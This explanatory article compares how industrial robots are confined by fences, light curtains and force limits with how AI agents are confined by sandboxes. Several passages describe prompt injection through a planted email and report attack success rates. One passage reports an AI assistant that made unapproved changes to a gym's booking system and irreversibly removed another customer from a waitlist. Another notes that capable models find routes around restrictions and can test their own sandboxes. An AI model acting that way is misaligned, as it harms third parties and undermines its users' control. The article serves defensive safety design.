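# Confinement as a safety measure, from industrial robot cells to AI agents

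## What does it mean to make a machine safe by confining it?

Confining a machine or a computer program means limiting what it can reach or do, so that its errors cause little harm. Factories have confined industrial robots for decades, mostly behind fences. Software developers now do something similar with AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. They run the agent in a sandbox, a software environment that restricts the files, networks and system functions it can use.

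Fences and sandboxes are built on the assumption that the machine inside will eventually do something wrong, and they are meant to keep its mistakes from harming anything that matters. A badly programmed robot behind a good fence ruins a batch of parts but does not injure the staff. The robot is still just as dangerous inside the fence, so safety depends heavily on the fence.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

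Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as physical injury or damage to health. A heavy steel arm swinging at speed is a hazard even in an empty building. Exposure begins when a person comes within reach of it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

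The probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a hazardous event, and whether anyone can avoid the harm once the event begins (Warren Forensics, *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding*, 2022). A fence lowers this probability almost entirely by reducing exposure.

As an invented example, suppose a robot arm makes a dangerous unplanned movement once in 1,000 hours of running, and someone is within its reach for one hour in ten. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 10,000 hours. If a fence reduces the time someone is within reach to one hour in 1,000, they coincide about once in a million hours, though the arm still makes dangerous movements as often as before and hits as hard.

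A fence protects people less than their rare trips inside it would suggest. They often go in because the robot has jammed or needs a new program, which is also when it is most likely to move unexpectedly. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter in the US workplace-safety regulator's technical manual, cites Swedish and Japanese studies indicating that many robot accidents happen during installation, programming, testing or repair, rather than during normal operation.

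### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a fixed order of preference called the hierarchy of controls. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), describes five levels, which the table lists from most to least preferred. The analogies in the right-hand column are not part of NIOSH's scheme.

| Level | In a workplace | Closest match for an AI agent |
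|---|---|---|
| Elimination: remove the hazard | Stop using a toxic chemical or a sharp tool | Drop the task, or do it without an agent |
| Substitution: use something safer | Replace solvent-based inks with plant-based ones | Use an ordinary script with fixed steps |
| Engineering controls: keep the hazard from reaching people | Barriers, ventilation, changes to equipment | A sandbox, or a database connection that can read but not write |
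| Administrative controls: change how people work | Training, job rotation, rules about who may enter | Written instructions to the agent, or a person who approves each step |
| Personal protective equipment | Gloves, hard hats, respirators | Backups, which soften the damage after an error |

The measures are ranked by how much human effort they require. Elimination comes first because no one can be exposed to a hazard that is gone. Substitution and engineering controls also work without much human effort. Administrative controls and protective equipment need constant effort from workers and supervisors, and fail when that effort lapses. NIOSH notes that engineering controls can cost more at the start than these last two measures, but tend to be cheaper to run.

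Confinement is an engineering control, the middle level of the hierarchy of controls. A factory uses it when it has decided that it needs a strong, fast arm and can't replace it with a weak, slow one. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original design, are hard for users to modify, and don't interfere with the work. The last condition matters for safety because a barrier that slows people down gives them a reason to get around it.

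According to OSHA, robot standards replace the hierarchy with a shorter, three-step method. It puts most of the duty on the robot's manufacturer and on the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation, and the employer comes last. In ISO's terms, the designer first tries inherently safe design, which changes the machine itself without adding guards. Safeguarding, which includes fences, deals with hazards that the designer cannot reasonably eliminate, and information for use (warnings, signs, manuals) covers what remains.

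The boundaries between levels are less clear in practice. Lockout means cutting a machine off from its energy sources and padlocking the cut-off points before anyone works on it. OSHA lists lockout procedures among the administrative controls even though a padlock is as physical as a fence, presumably because someone has to remember to put the padlock on.

### A fence and a sign

Suppose a robot is stacking boxes on a pallet, and one slides off and lands on the floor, well inside the robot's reach. The robot has paused, and a worker who is behind schedule sees the box.

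In one factory, the only protection is a yellow line on the floor and a sign that forbids entry while the robot is running. Workers stay safe only if they notice the sign, understand that a paused robot still counts as running, and obey even when boxes are piling up. In another factory, the robot is surrounded by a fence with a gate, and the gate has an interlock, a device that prevents dangerous movement while the gate is open. Once a worker opens the gate, the robot can't restart, even if the worker is tired, new, or unable to read a sign.

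OSHA treats signs, chains, ropes and flashing lights as "awareness devices", for use alongside other safeguards. It also lists reasons workers stop following instructions. Some skip steps because they are hurrying to restart production. The most common problem, according to OSHA, is that workers become so familiar with the installation that they put themselves in a dangerous position.

The fence also works only if someone makes it tall enough and places it far enough from the arm, someone tests the gate switch, and nobody removes a panel for convenience and forgets to put it back. So a barrier moves the burden from the person at the moment of danger to the people who design and maintain the installation, who usually have more time to think. But an instruction such as "Do nothing that might injure a colleague" can cover cases that no designer foresaw. Factories use both, and the main question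 is which one has to work when the other fails.

### Industrial robots and AI agents

The American standard that ANSI (the American National Standards Institute) quotes defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves in three or more axes. It is usually a jointed arm with a gripper, welding torch or other tool at the end, plus a controller and a handheld unit for programming new movements. A robot cell is the robot with its equipment and the safeguards around it. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) put the number of industrial robots in operation at a record 5 million in 2025, with more than 600,000 installed that year.

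These arms are dangerous to stand beside because they sweep through a volume much larger than their base and can be hard to predict. A robot repeats its program exactly if the parts and surroundings stay the same, but OSHA warns that programs are often complex, with some movements so rare that they surprise people.

Unlike a robot arm, the language model at the centre of an AI agent produces only text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request to run a command, read a file or use a service. Ordinary software around the model receives the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns the result as more text, and the model generates its next step from it. Everything an agent does in the world passes through tool calls, so they are the natural place for a barrier.

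Many tools work only for someone with a credential: a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written jointly by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes how agents use these keys and tokens to identify themselves to services and to one another. The service checks the credential but generally can't detect what prompted its use, so a request looks legitimate even if an attacker has stolen the agent's key or is steering the agent.

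Steering an agent is easier than it sounds because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the material an agent reads to steer it away from what its user wants. The guidance gives the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox. A criminal sends an email containing instructions for the agent, and the agent downloads malicious software. The criminal doesn't have to break into the system, because reading the email is part of the agent's job.

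Developers train models to resist prompt injection, with real success. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, a model the company has since superseded, on a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Single attempts succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the figure rose to 5–6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times. Those rates are good for a trained tendency but poor for a barrier. Anthropic makes the same distinction, writing that training and instructions "shape only what the agent tends to do", while the environment sets a hard limit on what it can reach. An instruction to leave the payroll files alone can be ignored, like a yellow line on the floor, whereas a sandbox without those files keeps them out of reach, as a fence would.

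For a machine, changing the thing itself usually ranks above putting a guard around it, because a motor too weak to break a bone stays too weak. The equivalent for an agent would be a model that reliably never does harm, which nobody can yet produce. Anthropic therefore advises developers to reverse the order, designing the confinement first and steering the model's behaviour second. This advice is sound given the limits of current training, but it would change if training became dependable enough.

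### How the idea grew up in two fields

General Motors installed the first industrial robot on an assembly line, a Unimate, at its plant in Trenton, New Jersey, in 1961. According to The Henry Ford's *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, it unloaded a die-casting press, which was hot, unpleasant work. Robots of this type could not sense a person in their path, so separating them from people became the normal safety measure. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* still describes traditional industrial robots as working in cells and cages away from people. From the late 1990s, laser scanners and later cameras replaced some fences, and collaborative robots, which work directly alongside people, now operate with much less separation.

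*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. The part for robot manufacturers now defines 81 terms, up from 38, including the robot cell and several kinds of space around the arm. The new edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, since so many robots are now connected to networks, which a fence does not protect.

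In computer science, the "confinement problem" is the task of constraining a program so that it cannot leak data. Butler Lampson named it in 1973. His paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem* considers a customer who runs a program that someone else wrote, such as one that calculates income tax. The customer has to give the program private financial data, and it could harm the customer by getting the tax wrong or by passing the data to the program's author. A leak is harder to detect because, unlike a wrong answer, it generally leaves no evidence.

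The simplest solution is total isolation, which forbids the program to call any other program. Lampson judged this impractical, because even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can carry information out through hidden channels. Under a looser, workable rule, a confined program may call another if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The core of the operating system can't itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson's argument also applies to physical barriers. Every confined space depends on someone trusting a part that nothing else confines, such as a gate switch or an operating system.

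Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint someone imposes on a program when it runs, not an inherent property of the program. Likewise, a robot is confined in its cell but not on the loading dock. The point matters more for an agent because its usefulness comes from its tool calls, and total isolation would reduce it to a chatbot. Each new tool makes the agent more useful but opens the enclosure a little further, allowing it not only to leak information but also to delete data, make payments and send messages.

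### Which side of the barrier the people are on

A fence around a factory robot mostly keeps people out of the machine's space. Someone has to enter that space to get hurt, so even a wildly swinging arm is harmless as long as nobody does. An AI agent on an office network starts out among other people's files, accounts and bookings, so it can do harm without anyone coming near it. A sandbox therefore has to keep the program away from what belongs to others.

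An AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user shows the difference. ABC News reported the case, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on the report in August. The assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this.

The contrast isn't perfect. Factories also confine the robot. Limiting devices keep the arm within its restricted space, the part of its full reach it is allowed to use, and the fence encloses a larger safeguarded space that people may enter only under set conditions. Prompt injection reaches an AI agent from outside, so a sandbox that controls only what leaves does not block it.

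A barrier's direction affects what it can achieve. The fence makes harm less likely by reducing exposure. With agents, the exposure is there from the start, and the sandbox mainly limits how severe the harm can be. Anthropic calls the most damage an agent could do its "blast radius", and reports that better training has steadily made failures less likely while the blast radius keeps growing. The company now routinely gives agents access that it would have refused a year earlier and that could take down one of its internal services. Anything inside the boundary stays at risk. For example, one Anthropic product confines the agent to a folder the user selects, but the agent can still wreck that folder if it goes wrong.

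Who or what tests a barrier also depends on its direction. People test a robot's fence when they are in a hurry or have a repair to finish, but the robot arm doesn't look for gaps. A confined program can test its own sandbox. Anthropic finds that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

Manufacturers have had more than sixty years to learn where their barriers fail, partly from deaths. NIOSH identified 41 deaths involving robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017. Such deaths often involve a false assumption, for example about where people would be or whether the power was off. Which assumptions failed, and which of those failures recur when the barrier confines a language model with tools and credentials?

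## What limits where a robot can move and how hard it can hit?

Deciding where to put a fence requires knowing how far the robot can reach. OSHA defines a robot's maximum space as the volume that all its parts can sweep, including the tool and whatever the tool is holding. Limiting devices reduce this to the restricted space, and the operating space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses while running its program. The safeguarded space, inside the fence or sensors, surrounds both the restricted and operating spaces.

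In an invented example, an arm can turn all the way round and reaches 3 m from the centre of its base with a box in its gripper. Seen from above, its maximum space is a circle of about 28 m². It is programmed to move boxes from a conveyor to a pallet, turning up to 60° to either side and reaching up to 2.2 m, so the operating space is only about 5 m². Limiting devices trip if the base turns 70° to either side, and the arm may need another 10° to stop, so the restricted space is a 160° sector of about 12.6 m². A 7 m by 4.5 m fence leaves half a metre of clearance around this sector and gives a safeguarded space of 31.5 m². Without limiting devices, the same clearance would require a 7 m by 7 m fence.

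At full reach, the arm travels half a metre in its last 10° of rotation. OSHA defines the edge of the restricted space as the point where the arm comes to rest after the limiting device trips, so worn brakes or a heavier load can enlarge the space even if no one changes a setting.

The operating space offers no protection. OSHA warns that one program can call another with different speeds and positions, and the arm may then move anywhere in the restricted space. A worker who watches this arm use the same 5 m² for an hour may wrongly conclude that the rest of the floor is safe.

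### Stops, switches and software

OSHA's definition requires a limiting device to work independently of the robot's control program and application programs. A line in the program that restricts the arm to within 60° therefore doesn't count, since an error in that same program could send the arm the wrong way.

The simplest limiting device is a mechanical stop, a steel block in the path of a joint. It needs no power and no measurements, but the block and its bolts have to absorb the energy of a loaded arm at full speed. It fails if someone fits weak bolts, leaves it off after a repair, or keeps using it after a collision has cracked it. It also holds one joint to one range until someone moves the block.

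When a robot's joint reaches a set angle, a cam on the joint presses a limit switch, a relay cuts the power to the motors, and the brakes stop the arm. Any of these parts can fail. A loose cam trips the switch too late, and a relay whose contacts have welded together doesn't cut the power. Such faults can stay hidden for years because a correctly programmed arm never reaches the switch.

A safety-rated software limit uses sensors that measure the angle of each joint. A safety controller calculates from these angles where the arm and tool are, and stops them at a boundary. The boundary can have almost any shape and can change during work, for example to keep the robot in one half of the cell while someone loads parts in the other.

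This flexibility makes safety depend on settings that someone has to enter correctly. If a technician fits a gripper that is 20 cm longer and forgets to update the settings, the controller will still use the old gripper's length, and the new one can stick out past the boundary. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers ways of verifying such settings, including checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings, which changes if they do. Comparing it with the last recorded value quickly detects a change, but can't show that the settings suit the gripper now on the arm. Barriers around AI agents are mostly software too, and they also depend on correct settings.

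### How reliable does a safety function have to be?

A safety function detects an event, processes the signal and switches something off. For example, when a worker opens a gate, a switch registers it, a logic unit evaluates the signal, and relays cut the power to the robot. The standard ISO 13849-1 grades these functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). The failure rates below come from a 2017 guide to the standard by IFA, the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The last column converts them into years of continuous operation.

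| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

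A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when needed. It can lead to injury only if someone opens the gate before the fault is noticed.

Designers choose the required level by asking how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. IFA gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The blade can amputate a hand, the operator routinely reaches under it, and it drops too fast to dodge. The guillotine's safety functions therefore need level e.

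Good components help, but the higher levels usually also call for redundancy and fault detection. Suppose a gate has two switches and one sticks. The gate still works, so nobody notices that it now depends on a single switch. If the controller compares the two signals each time the gate opens, it can detect the stuck switch and keep the robot from restarting.

ISO 13849-1 sorts designs into categories by how they handle such faults. A category 2 design can have a single channel, but it must test itself, generally at least 100 times as often as the function is needed. Category 3 must tolerate any single fault, and category 4 must also tolerate an accumulation of undetected faults. According to *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from DGUV, the German accident insurers' umbrella body, the tests must detect at least 60% of dangerous faults in category 2 and 99% in category 4.

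Redundancy protects much less if both channels can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two switches has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in a million. But if 2% of failures come from a shared cause, such as overheating or dirt, that chance rises to about 1 in 50,000, roughly 20 times higher. Designers have to score at least 65 of 100 points on a checklist of countermeasures against shared causes.

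Two copies of the same faulty program will fail together. Design errors don't occur at a random rate that can be listed in a table, so the standard tries to prevent them through rules for specifying, reviewing and testing software. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

A safety function also needs a safe state to bring the machine to, and cutting the power does not always produce one. An arm holding a heavy part can sag or drop when its motors lose power, so it needs brakes that hold without electricity. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition added a requirement to hold the arm in a safe position during a power failure.

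### Limiting how hard the robot hits

People sometimes have to be within reach of a moving robot. While programming it by hand, they run it at no more than 250 mm per second and hold a three-position switch called an enabling device. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if a frightened person lets go or squeezes hard.

In power and force limiting, a robot works on its own among people and may touch them, as long as the contact is gentle enough. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, sets limits on force and pressure for each part of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits largely to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The specification allows at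 least twice as much force in a brief bump as in sustained pressure.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass *m*<sub>R</sub>, the mass that the person feels at the point of contact. The body part has an effective mass *m*<sub>H</sub> and starts at rest, and the spring has the stiffness *k* of its tissue. The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the tissue until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the force *F* is at its peak, and the kinetic energy that the masses have lost is stored in the tissue:

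½ *μv*² = *F*² / 2*k*, where *μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

Solving for speed gives the limit:

*v*<sub>max</sub> = *F*<sub>max</sub> / √(*kμ*)

If the body part is trapped against a table, it can't move away, so it acts as if it had infinite mass. *μ* then equals the robot's effective mass.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues calculated the speed limit for a UR10e, a robot arm designed to work near people, coming down on a hand in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020). The permitted force is 140 N, and the hand's stiffness is 75,000 N/m. The arm's moving parts weigh about 30 kg, and the specification counts half of that plus any load, so the effective mass without a load is 15 kg. The speed limit for a trapped hand is therefore 140 / √(75,000 × 15), or 0.13 m/s. If the arm were carrying 5 kg, the limit would fall to 0.11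 m/s.

The permitted force for a brief bump is 280 N, which doubles the speed limit to 0.26 m/s if the hand can't move away. If the hand is free to move and has an assumed effective mass of 0.6 kg, the formula gives a limit of about 1.3 m/s, ten times the 0.13 m/s limit for a trapped hand. Keeping hard surfaces out from under the robot's arm may therefore improve productivity more than using a lighter robot would.

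The formula is only a rough guide. Svarny and colleagues drove the UR10e and another arm into a measuring device more than 400 times each, and found that at the same speed, the force could be more than twice as high in one part of the workspace as in another. The force was greatest low down and close to the base. The half-the-weight rule ignores the fact that effective mass depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact, so it makes robots needlessly slow in some positions and dangerously fast in others.

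The robot's own force setting didn't prevent hard impacts either. The UR10e was on its second most restrictive safety setting, with a nominal force limit of 120 N, yet some impacts at 0.4 m/s or less exceeded 500 N, the most the device could measure. A robot can react to a collision only after it has begun, and by then the robot's mass and speed have largely determined the first peak in force. The same setting allowed speeds of up to 0.75 m/s, more than five times the calculated limit for a trapped hand. Anyone installing such a robot should measure the forces in the workplace instead of relying on the formula or a preset.

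The pain limits are uncertain too. Svarny and colleagues cite newer studies that found lower pain thresholds and large differences between people, although many in the field consider the existing limits too strict. Limits based on pain are also cautious, because pain usually begins well before injury.

### What changed in 2025

Limiting a robot arm's force doesn't help much if the arm is holding something sharp. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a weak, force-limited robot would be acceptable if it had to handle a knife. For this reason, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications, which include the tool, the workpiece and the task. A buyer can no longer assume that a robot is safe to stand beside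 because it was sold as collaborative. Zanella and colleagues note that the new edition keeps the contact limits from the 2016 specification.

The new edition also states explicitly much that the 2011 edition only implied. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, writes that the part for robot manufacturers now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from "just a few". These include limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which matter because a fence or sensor may not protect people if the arm takes longer to stop than the designer assumed. She adds that every manufacturer has gaps to close. She also notes that a robot cell doesn't need a fence if something else protects people, such as scanners or the robot's own safety functions.

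The 2011 edition required performance level d for the safety functions of every robot. The new edition requires only level b for Class I robots, which weigh at most 10 kg, move no faster than 250 mm per second and exert no more than 50 N. Level b permits up to ten times as many dangerous failures per hour. That is reasonable for a machine that can do little harm, but even a small robot can be dangerous if it holds a blade. According to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, the standard now lists a default level for each safety function of a complete installation, and designers can choose a different level if a detailed risk assessment justifies it.

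Under the new cybersecurity requirements, manufacturers must assess whether an attack could create a safety risk and, if so, add protection such as user authentication and encrypted communication. If a robot's boundary is only a setting in a networked controller, an intruder can change it without entering the building. Performance levels don't measure this risk, because they describe how often parts fail by chance, whereas an attacker can choose when to strike and disable both channels at once. DGUV confirms that IT security is covered in other documents, not in ISO 13849-1.

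These changes will take years to reach most factories. The European edition of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) gives national standards bodies until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting standards. The standard doesn't apply to robots built before it was published, which include most of the 5 million now in operation.

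## How far from the danger must a light curtain stand?

Many robot cells have an open side so that workers can load parts without opening a gate. A light curtain often guards this side with a row of light beams, and signals the robot to stop when something interrupts them. Unlike a fence, it can't hold anyone back, and the robot takes a moment to stop, so the curtain must stand far enough away that the arm has stopped before a person can reach it.

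### From a broken beam to a stopped robot

Suppose a worker walking towards a moving arm breaks a beam with her hand. As with a gate switch, a controller must evaluate the signal and relays must cut the power before the brakes begin to slow the arm. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* adds up similar delays for presses. The times below are invented, and the last column shows how far the worker walks in that time at 1.6 m/s.

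| Stage | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| The curtain registers the broken beam | 0.02 s | 32 mm |
| The controller and relays cut the power | 0.04 s | 64 mm |
| The brakes bring the arm to rest | 0.24 s | 384 mm |
| Total | 0.30 s | 480 mm |

The electronics account for only a fifth of this delay, so a slower arm or a lighter load could shorten it much more than a faster curtain would.

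Designers have to plan for the worst case, because an arm carrying a heavy part at full speed takes longer to stop than it does on a gentle test run. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, tells designers who measure the stopping time to use the highest of ten measurements. If two redundant parts can each stop the machine, the distance is calculated from the slower one, according to Banner Engineering's *Safety Distance Calculation Safety Solution Guide* (2025).

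### The classic formula

For many years, designers have calculated the distance as follows:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*

*S* is the minimum distance from the curtain to the nearest point of danger. *K* is a person's approach speed, and *T* is the total time from when a beam is broken until the dangerous movement stops. *C* allows for how far a hand can get through the beams before it breaks one.

This allowance depends on the curtain's resolution *d*, the size of the smallest object it reliably detects. A resolution of 14 mm, fine enough for a finger, needs no allowance. For resolutions between 14 and 40 mm, *C* is 8 × (*d* − 14) mm. At 30 mm, fingers can slip between the beams before the hand breaks one, so *C* is 128 mm. With the 0.3 s stop from the table, the distance is:

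1600 × 0.3 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 480 + 128 = 608 mm

If the robot takes 0.5 s to stop, the distance rises to 800 + 128 = 928 mm. Each extra tenth of a second adds 160 mm.

The 1600 mm/s in this calculation is a walking speed. For hands and arms, the standard uses 2000 mm/s. Pilz explains that if the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 mm, designers may recalculate with the lower one, as long as the result doesn't fall below 500 mm. In the example, the higher speed gives 728 mm, so the 608 mm from the lower speed is allowed. This is presumably because an arm can reach across a short gap, but a person has to step to cross a longer one.

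For mechanical power presses, OSHA uses a simpler formula, set in US law. It multiplies the stopping time by 63 inches per second, which is also 1600 mm/s, and adds no distance for reaching through the beams. That would put the curtain in the example only 480 mm from the danger. ANSI's press standard does add distance for reaching through. Both American formulas assume that hands move at 63 inches per second, while the international standard assumes they move 25% faster. Banner Engineering notes that designers may use up to 100 inches per second, depending on the circumstances.

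These speeds come partly from old studies of people feeding presses, according to DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026). In a newer test, 20 people assembled parts at a real turntable next to a virtual robot, and the results confirmed both speeds. But ISO explicitly leaves out running, jumping and falling. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 480 mm in 0.16 s, while the arm in the example is still moving. A curtain at the minimum distance therefore protects someone who walks in absent-mindedly much better than someone who trips or runs.

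### What the 2024 edition changed

The standard for positioning safeguards, ISO 13855, grew out of a European standard from 1998. Its third edition appeared in November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025), an interview published by a sensor manufacturer. The formula is now:

*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*<sub>DS</sub> + *Z*

*D*<sub>DS</sub>, which replaces *C*, is the furthest that someone can reach over, through or under the detection zone before the device responds. Controls, Drives & Automation lists reaching under as one of the additions. *Z* covers supplements that depend on the application, such as a scanner's measuring error. If nobody can reach over or under the curtain in the example and no supplement applies, the answer is still 608 mm.

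Cameras and laser scanners usually have coarser resolution than light curtains, so they need a larger safety distance. DGUV calculates this distance for a device that monitors the space around a robot from above. The calculation again uses a stopping time of 0.3 s, and it adds 50 mm for error in locating the person, plus the size of the smallest detectable object.

| Smallest detectable object | Reach before detection | Required distance |
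|---|---|---|
| 55 mm | 388 mm (forearm and hand) | 973 mm |
| 70 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1450 mm |
| 200 mm | 850 mm (whole arm) | 1580 mm |

Improving the device's resolution from 200 mm to 70 mm saves only 130 mm of floor. Improving it further, from 70 mm to 55 mm, saves 477 mm, because the device can then typically detect an arm from the elbow upwards. A buyer who compares two cameras only by resolution could easily miss this difference in floor space.

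### Gates and area scanners

An interlocked gate needs distance too. Someone who opens it can walk in while the arm is still slowing down, and a gate can open slightly before its switch responds. The 2024 edition has calculations for both. If a machine takes 5 s to run down, the walking term alone is 8 m, which few factories could spare. Designers can instead use guard locking, in which a bolt holds the gate shut until the machine has stopped. The person has to wait, but the distance no longer has to allow for the stopping time.

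A solid gate can also catch objects that a machine throws. Light beams can't, and ISO's distances don't cover ejected parts.

An area scanner sweeps a laser over part of the floor, often at about ankle height, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. It detects people for as long as they stand in the monitored area, whereas a curtain detects them only while they are in the beams. But a person can lean and reach over the area before stepping into it, and DGUV gives 1200 mm for this reach. With a 0.3 s stop, the edge of the area must be 480 + 1200 = 1680 mm from the danger before any supplements, nearly three times the distance for the light curtain.

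Designers can surround the stopping zone with a warning zone to reduce needless stops, which tempt workers to bypass the device. In DGUV's virtual test, people strayed into an invisible stopping zone less often with a warning zone than with a line on the floor or no marking. They strayed into a box-shaped zone more often than a spherical one, partly because the box's corners stuck out into their path.

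### Speed and separation monitoring

A fixed distance has to assume that the robot is always moving at full speed. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the gap between robot and person, and the robot slows down, changes course or stops to keep that gap large enough. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066 for the gap required at any moment:

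*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

*S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is how far it moves while braking. *C* is again the allowance for reach, and the *Z* terms cover uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

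*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* replaces the first three terms with speeds and times. If the person approaches at *v*<sub>h</sub>, the robot at *v*<sub>r</sub>, the system takes *t*<sub>1</sub> to react and the robot takes *t*<sub>2</sub> to brake, they become:

(*v*<sub>r</sub> + *v*<sub>h</sub>) × *t*<sub>1</sub> + (*v*<sub>r</sub>/2 + *v*<sub>h</sub>) × *t*<sub>2</sub>

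The second part uses half the robot's speed because an arm that brakes evenly to a stop travels half as far as it would at full speed in the same time.

For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is approaching at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 s, the arm brakes in 0.3 s, the person's reach is 0.85 m and the uncertainty is 0.05 m. The person and the arm close 0.26 m during the reaction and 0.63 m during braking, so the required gap is 0.26 + 0.63 + 0.85 + 0.05 = 1.79 m. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 s and the required gap falls to 1.21 m. Slowing the arm further makes little difference, because the gap must be 1.06 m even when the arm is barely moving, and most of that is the person's reach.

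The reaction time in this formula must also be the worst case, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out. Software that is usually fast but occasionally slow therefore needs a gap long enough for its slowest reaction. If the system in the example sometimes takes 0.5 s to react instead of 0.1 s, the required gap at the higher speed grows by more than a metre, to 2.83 m.

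### Standing beyond the curtain

The worker who broke the beam may keep walking until she is completely inside the cell. The beams behind her are then unbroken again, and the curtain sends the same signal as it would for an empty cell. If that signal alone restarted the robot, the robot would start with her beside it.

ISO therefore requires extra protection against a restart wherever a person can get completely inside. The usual solution is a reset button outside the cell, ideally in a place with a view of the whole cell. The robot stays stopped until someone presses it. Under the 2024 edition, designers must also check whether someone inside could reach the button over, under, around or through the safeguard. Safety still depends on whoever presses the button looking properly, so a colleague crouching behind a pallet is at risk. In fenced cells with locked gates, engineers also commonly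 install scanners or pressure-sensitive mats to make sure nobody is trapped inside, according to Control Design.

According to OSHA, a robot in a monitored standstill may restart automatically, without a button press, if the system keeps monitoring the space and can ensure that no worker is in it. A sensor that covers only part of the space can't ensure this.

CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* describes a 2015 death at a water-bottling company. A laser-guided vehicle had stopped because its sensors detected an object in its path, and it was designed to restart automatically once the object was gone. Investigators believe that a worker tried to remove a piece of plastic from the raised forks without using the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under them, outside the sensor's path. Once the object was gone, the vehicle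 restarted and the forks came down on him. The automatic restart was unsafe because someone could still be in danger when the sensor detected nothing in the vehicle's path.

Some light sensors start machines instead of stopping them, and the two kinds can look the same to a person inside the cell. *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, describes the death of a machine operator at a fertiliser factory. He entered the fenced area while a palletiser, a robot that stacks goods on pallets, still had power. He accidentally triggered a light sensor, and the robot's arm trapped him. The fence also had a gap that people could squeeze through without triggering any safety device. NIOSH published a Nebraska state investigator's report on a similar death in 1999, when a man's foot tripped a light sensor and a robotic platform came down. HSE Network (2026) reported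 that in October 2024 a supervisor triggered a sensor while walking along a stationary conveyor and survived with multiple fractures and two collapsed lungs.

### Reaching over and crawling under

The distance formula only works if the person can't avoid the beams. If someone can reach over the curtain, the designer has to make it taller or move it farther from the danger. In DGUV's example, a device that detects 55 mm objects needs extra distance for reaching over unless its upper edge is at least 2.2 m high. For a device that detects 70 mm objects, 1.4 m is enough because its distance already allows for a whole arm.

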